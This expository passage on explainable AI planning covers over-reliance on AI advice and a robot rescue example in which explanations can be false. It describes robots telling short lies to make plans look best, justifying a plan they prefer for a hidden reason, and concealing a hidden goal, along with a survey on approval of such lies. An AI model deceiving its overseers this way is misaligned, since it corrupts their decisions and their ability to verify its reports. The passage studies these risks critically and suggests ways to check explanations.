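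This preference can lead to mistakes. Suppose the robot finds both the corridor and the stairs closed, and "that wing has collapsed" would explain both. The chance of a collapse is 2%, while independent accidents would close the corridor 20% of the time and the stairs 15% of the time. Two separate accidents are then more likely than a collapse, with a probability of 0.20 × 0.15, or 3%, even though they are a less simple explanation. *The Flatland Fallacy* proposes that simple accounts of complex things also give people a false sense of understanding.

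Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2017) found the opposite preference in *Evaluating Everyday Explanations*. When people rated explanations that answered ordinary questions, they preferred those with more causes. The difference may arise because an extra cause in an everyday explanation often fills a gap, whereas a second disease adds nothing if one disease already explains both symptoms. Neither preference shows that the chosen explanation is true.

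In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident that an answer was right, although the answers were no more accurate. But readers don't always like more text, since R1's long traces got low ratings in Bhambri and colleagues' study. People may find a fluent paragraph more reassuring than pages of false starts.

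### Agreeing with a machine that is wrong

An explanation that persuades people to accept a machine's recommendation can do harm only when the recommendation is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

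In a hypothetical case, a robot proposes 100 routes, of which 80 are good, and a commander accepts or rejects each one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good routes she accepts | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Bad routes she accepts | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct decisions in total | 72 | 78 |

With explanations, she makes more correct decisions, but only because she accepts more routes, both good and bad, and most of the routes are good. The explanations make her worse at telling good routes from bad. If the robot were right only half the time and she accepted good and bad routes at the same rates, explanations would reduce her correct decisions from about 68 in 100 to 60. Studies of reliance therefore need to report *over-reliance*, which is how often people follow wrong advice, separately from overall accuracy.

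Explanations can reduce over-reliance on an AI when they make its answers easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but not in easy ones. Checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze from scratch, but it saves almost no time in a small one.

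Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In a simplified version, checking is worthwhile if

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the advice is wrong, L is the loss from following wrong advice, and c is the cost of a check that would reveal the error. Suppose the commander thinks 10% of the robot's routes are bad, and a bad route loses 30 minutes. The expected loss is 3 minutes, so an inspection that takes 5 minutes isn't worth it. If the robot sends a photograph that she can check in 1 minute, it is. A persuasive explanation that is hard to check works against her, because it lowers her estimate of p and leaves c as it was.

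The copying-machine result fits this account too, since people seemed to consider the reason only when agreeing would cost them more.

Checking a whole plan is harder than checking one answer. If a plan has ten steps and each is right 98% of the time, the whole plan is right only about 82% of the time. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied this kind of judgment with 248 people who used language-model agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. The agents wrote a plan, then carried it out in a simulation, and people could take part at either stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution. However, people easily trusted bad plans that looked plausible.

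### Corrections that are false

A false explanation can make a plan look plausible. Model reconciliation succeeds when the plan looks best in the listener's model, and a false correction to that model can achieve this as well as a true one. The original method rules out lies by separately requiring each change to bring the listener's model closer to the robot's. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati examine what happens without this requirement.

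In their example, Dave, a supervisor outside a damaged building, asks a robot for a photograph of the swimming pool. The robot plans to go through the pump room, and Dave asks why, because his blueprint shows direct paths from the engine room to the pool. Any of these replies would satisfy him.

| What the robot tells Dave | Changes to his model | True? | Does the plan now look best? |
|---|---|---|---|
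| There is rubble in two places | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| There is no door between the engine room and the pool | 1 | No | Yes |
| Rubble is blocking that door | 1 | No | Yes |
| There is a monster in that area | 1 | No | Yes |

The lies are shorter than the truth, so a program that searched only for the shortest successful explanation would choose one of them. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the lie about the missing door a *lie of omission*, because the robot denies part of its own model, and the other two *lies of commission*, because the robot invents something. In everyday speech, a lie of omission means leaving something out, which a minimal explanation may also do.

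Lying increases the number of possibilities a program has to consider. If the two models differ in n statements, there are 2ⁿ sets of true corrections, or 32 for five differences. If the program may change any statement in either model, and each model has 20, there could be 2⁴⁰ altered models, about a trillion. Sreedharan and colleagues note that telling the truth may therefore be computationally easier. But this is weak protection against short lies, because a program that tries single changes first would examine at most 40 models before it found the missing door.

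The plan doesn't have to be good for the listener to accept it. Chakraborti and Kambhampati define a *persuasion process* that takes only the listener's model M^H and a plan π, and looks for any model M̂ in which π is optimal, meaning C(π, M̂) = C*(M̂). It doesn't use the robot's own model. Suppose the rescue robot prefers a 12-minute route because its designers rewarded it for mapping new rooms. It could tell the commander that the corridor, the stairs and the 7-minute detour are all impassable. The 12-minute route would then be the best one in her model, so she would have no better alternative to suggest.

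A robot can also mislead people without telling them anything. In the same paper, the robot climbs over the rubble, the direct route Dave expects, because its hidden goal is to relax by the pool. Dave has no reason to question this, because the same plan is best for both the hidden goal and the one he gave the robot. Sreedharan and colleagues describe planners designed to choose movements consistent with several goals. If an opponent considers k goals equally likely and the observed movements fit all of them, the chance of guessing the real one is no better than 1 in k. This is the opposite of legible behaviour, and it relies on the same model of the observer.

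Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that, apart from the omissions in minimal explanations, a planner will deceive people in these ways only if someone programs it to. That holds for a planner that searches through explicit facts. A language model trained on people's approval might learn to give false corrections that nobody designed, because its training rewards whatever the listener accepts. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive explanations from AI systems can also strengthen people's belief in misinformation.

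### Whether people approve

Some people think a false explanation is acceptable if it helps the team. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) asked 147 people recruited online to imagine searching an earthquake-damaged building with a teammate. In one scenario, the teammate asks about a roundabout route. A truthful explanation would have to list every pile of rubble, but falsely saying that one door is blocked would be enough. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether it was fine to give the false explanation. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), describes the same study.

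Of the 147 participants, 49 considered scenarios in which both teammates were human, 50 judged a robot that misled a human, and 48 imagined misleading a robot themselves. In all three groups, opinion tended to split into two camps, with few people in the middle. Across the scenarios, people judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so, and were more tolerant when the robot was deceived. About 60% approved of the white lie to a robot. When participants learned that the deceived teammate would probably find out, approval of white lies disappeared unless that teammate was a robot.

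Participants were much more positive about a different kind of explanation, namely that the left and right parts of the building have no connection in the upper part of the map. This was true, but the planner hadn't used it to work out the route. With a human teammate, only 15% objected and more than half approved, and support was even higher in the two groups with a robot. People therefore seem willing to accept a sound justification even when they know it doesn't describe how the planner reached its decision.

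Sreedharan and colleagues conclude from the study that lay users seem open to deception when it is guaranteed to help the team. The study is weaker evidence for letting robots lie to people than this conclusion suggests, because the statements participants rated specified that the lie would work, and nobody imagined being the person deceived. Someone who approves of lying to save a teammate's time may still object to a robot deciding what she should know.

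The guarantee is also hard to provide. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may have a faulty sensor or have overlooked something, and that people may blame it more for a lie that goes wrong than for an honest mistake. A lie can do damage even when the robot is right about the route. If it tells the commander that a usable door is blocked, she will still believe this after the robot has moved on, and may send a stretcher team the long way round.

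Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare deception by machines with medicine, where doctors once had considerable freedom to withhold bad news. Support for the practice has fallen among both doctors and patients. They suggest that people should at least consent in advance to a machine that may deceive them. But a commander who knows that a robot sometimes lies has to doubt its true explanations too.

### What a listener can check

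True and false corrections both make the plan look best, so the commander can't use that to tell them apart. She has to compare a correction with other information, and what information she can use depends on what the robot has told her.

| What the robot offers | What she can do | What could still mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| A clip or a highlighted image | Look again at the full recording, including the parts the robot left out | The highlighted region may not have affected the choice |
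| A concept, such as "rubble" | Have the robot label new photographs, including some borderline cases | The robot may recognise rubble correctly and still turn for another reason |
| A correction to her floor plan | Look at the place, or ask someone who has been there | The correction may be true but leave out something that matters |
| A consequence, such as "I would get stuck" | Try the foil, in a simulator or with a spare robot | The simulator may contain the same mistake as the robot's model |
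| A goal | Block the route and see whether the robot finds another way to the same place | The new route may also serve a goal the robot hasn't mentioned |

Most of these checks work better if the evidence doesn't come from the robot. A robot that falsely reports a blocked door could support the report with a simulation in which the door is blocked. A photograph from a helicopter or a call to a firefighter on that floor could show that the report is false. Claims about the robot itself, such as "my left motor is overheating", are harder to check from outside, though an engineer with access to the sensor records could check them.

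She also doesn't need to check every claim, because some would do more harm than others if they were false. In the earlier example, the robot takes a 7-minute detour and reports rubble in the corridor, collapsed stairs and a flooded shortcut. If the report about the stairs is false, she loses 1 minute, because the stairs would have taken 6. She loses 3 minutes if the report about the corridor is false, and 4 if the one about the shortcut is. If all three are equally doubtful and equally easy to check, she should check the flooding first. She can leave the locked door until last, because it is on none of the routes.
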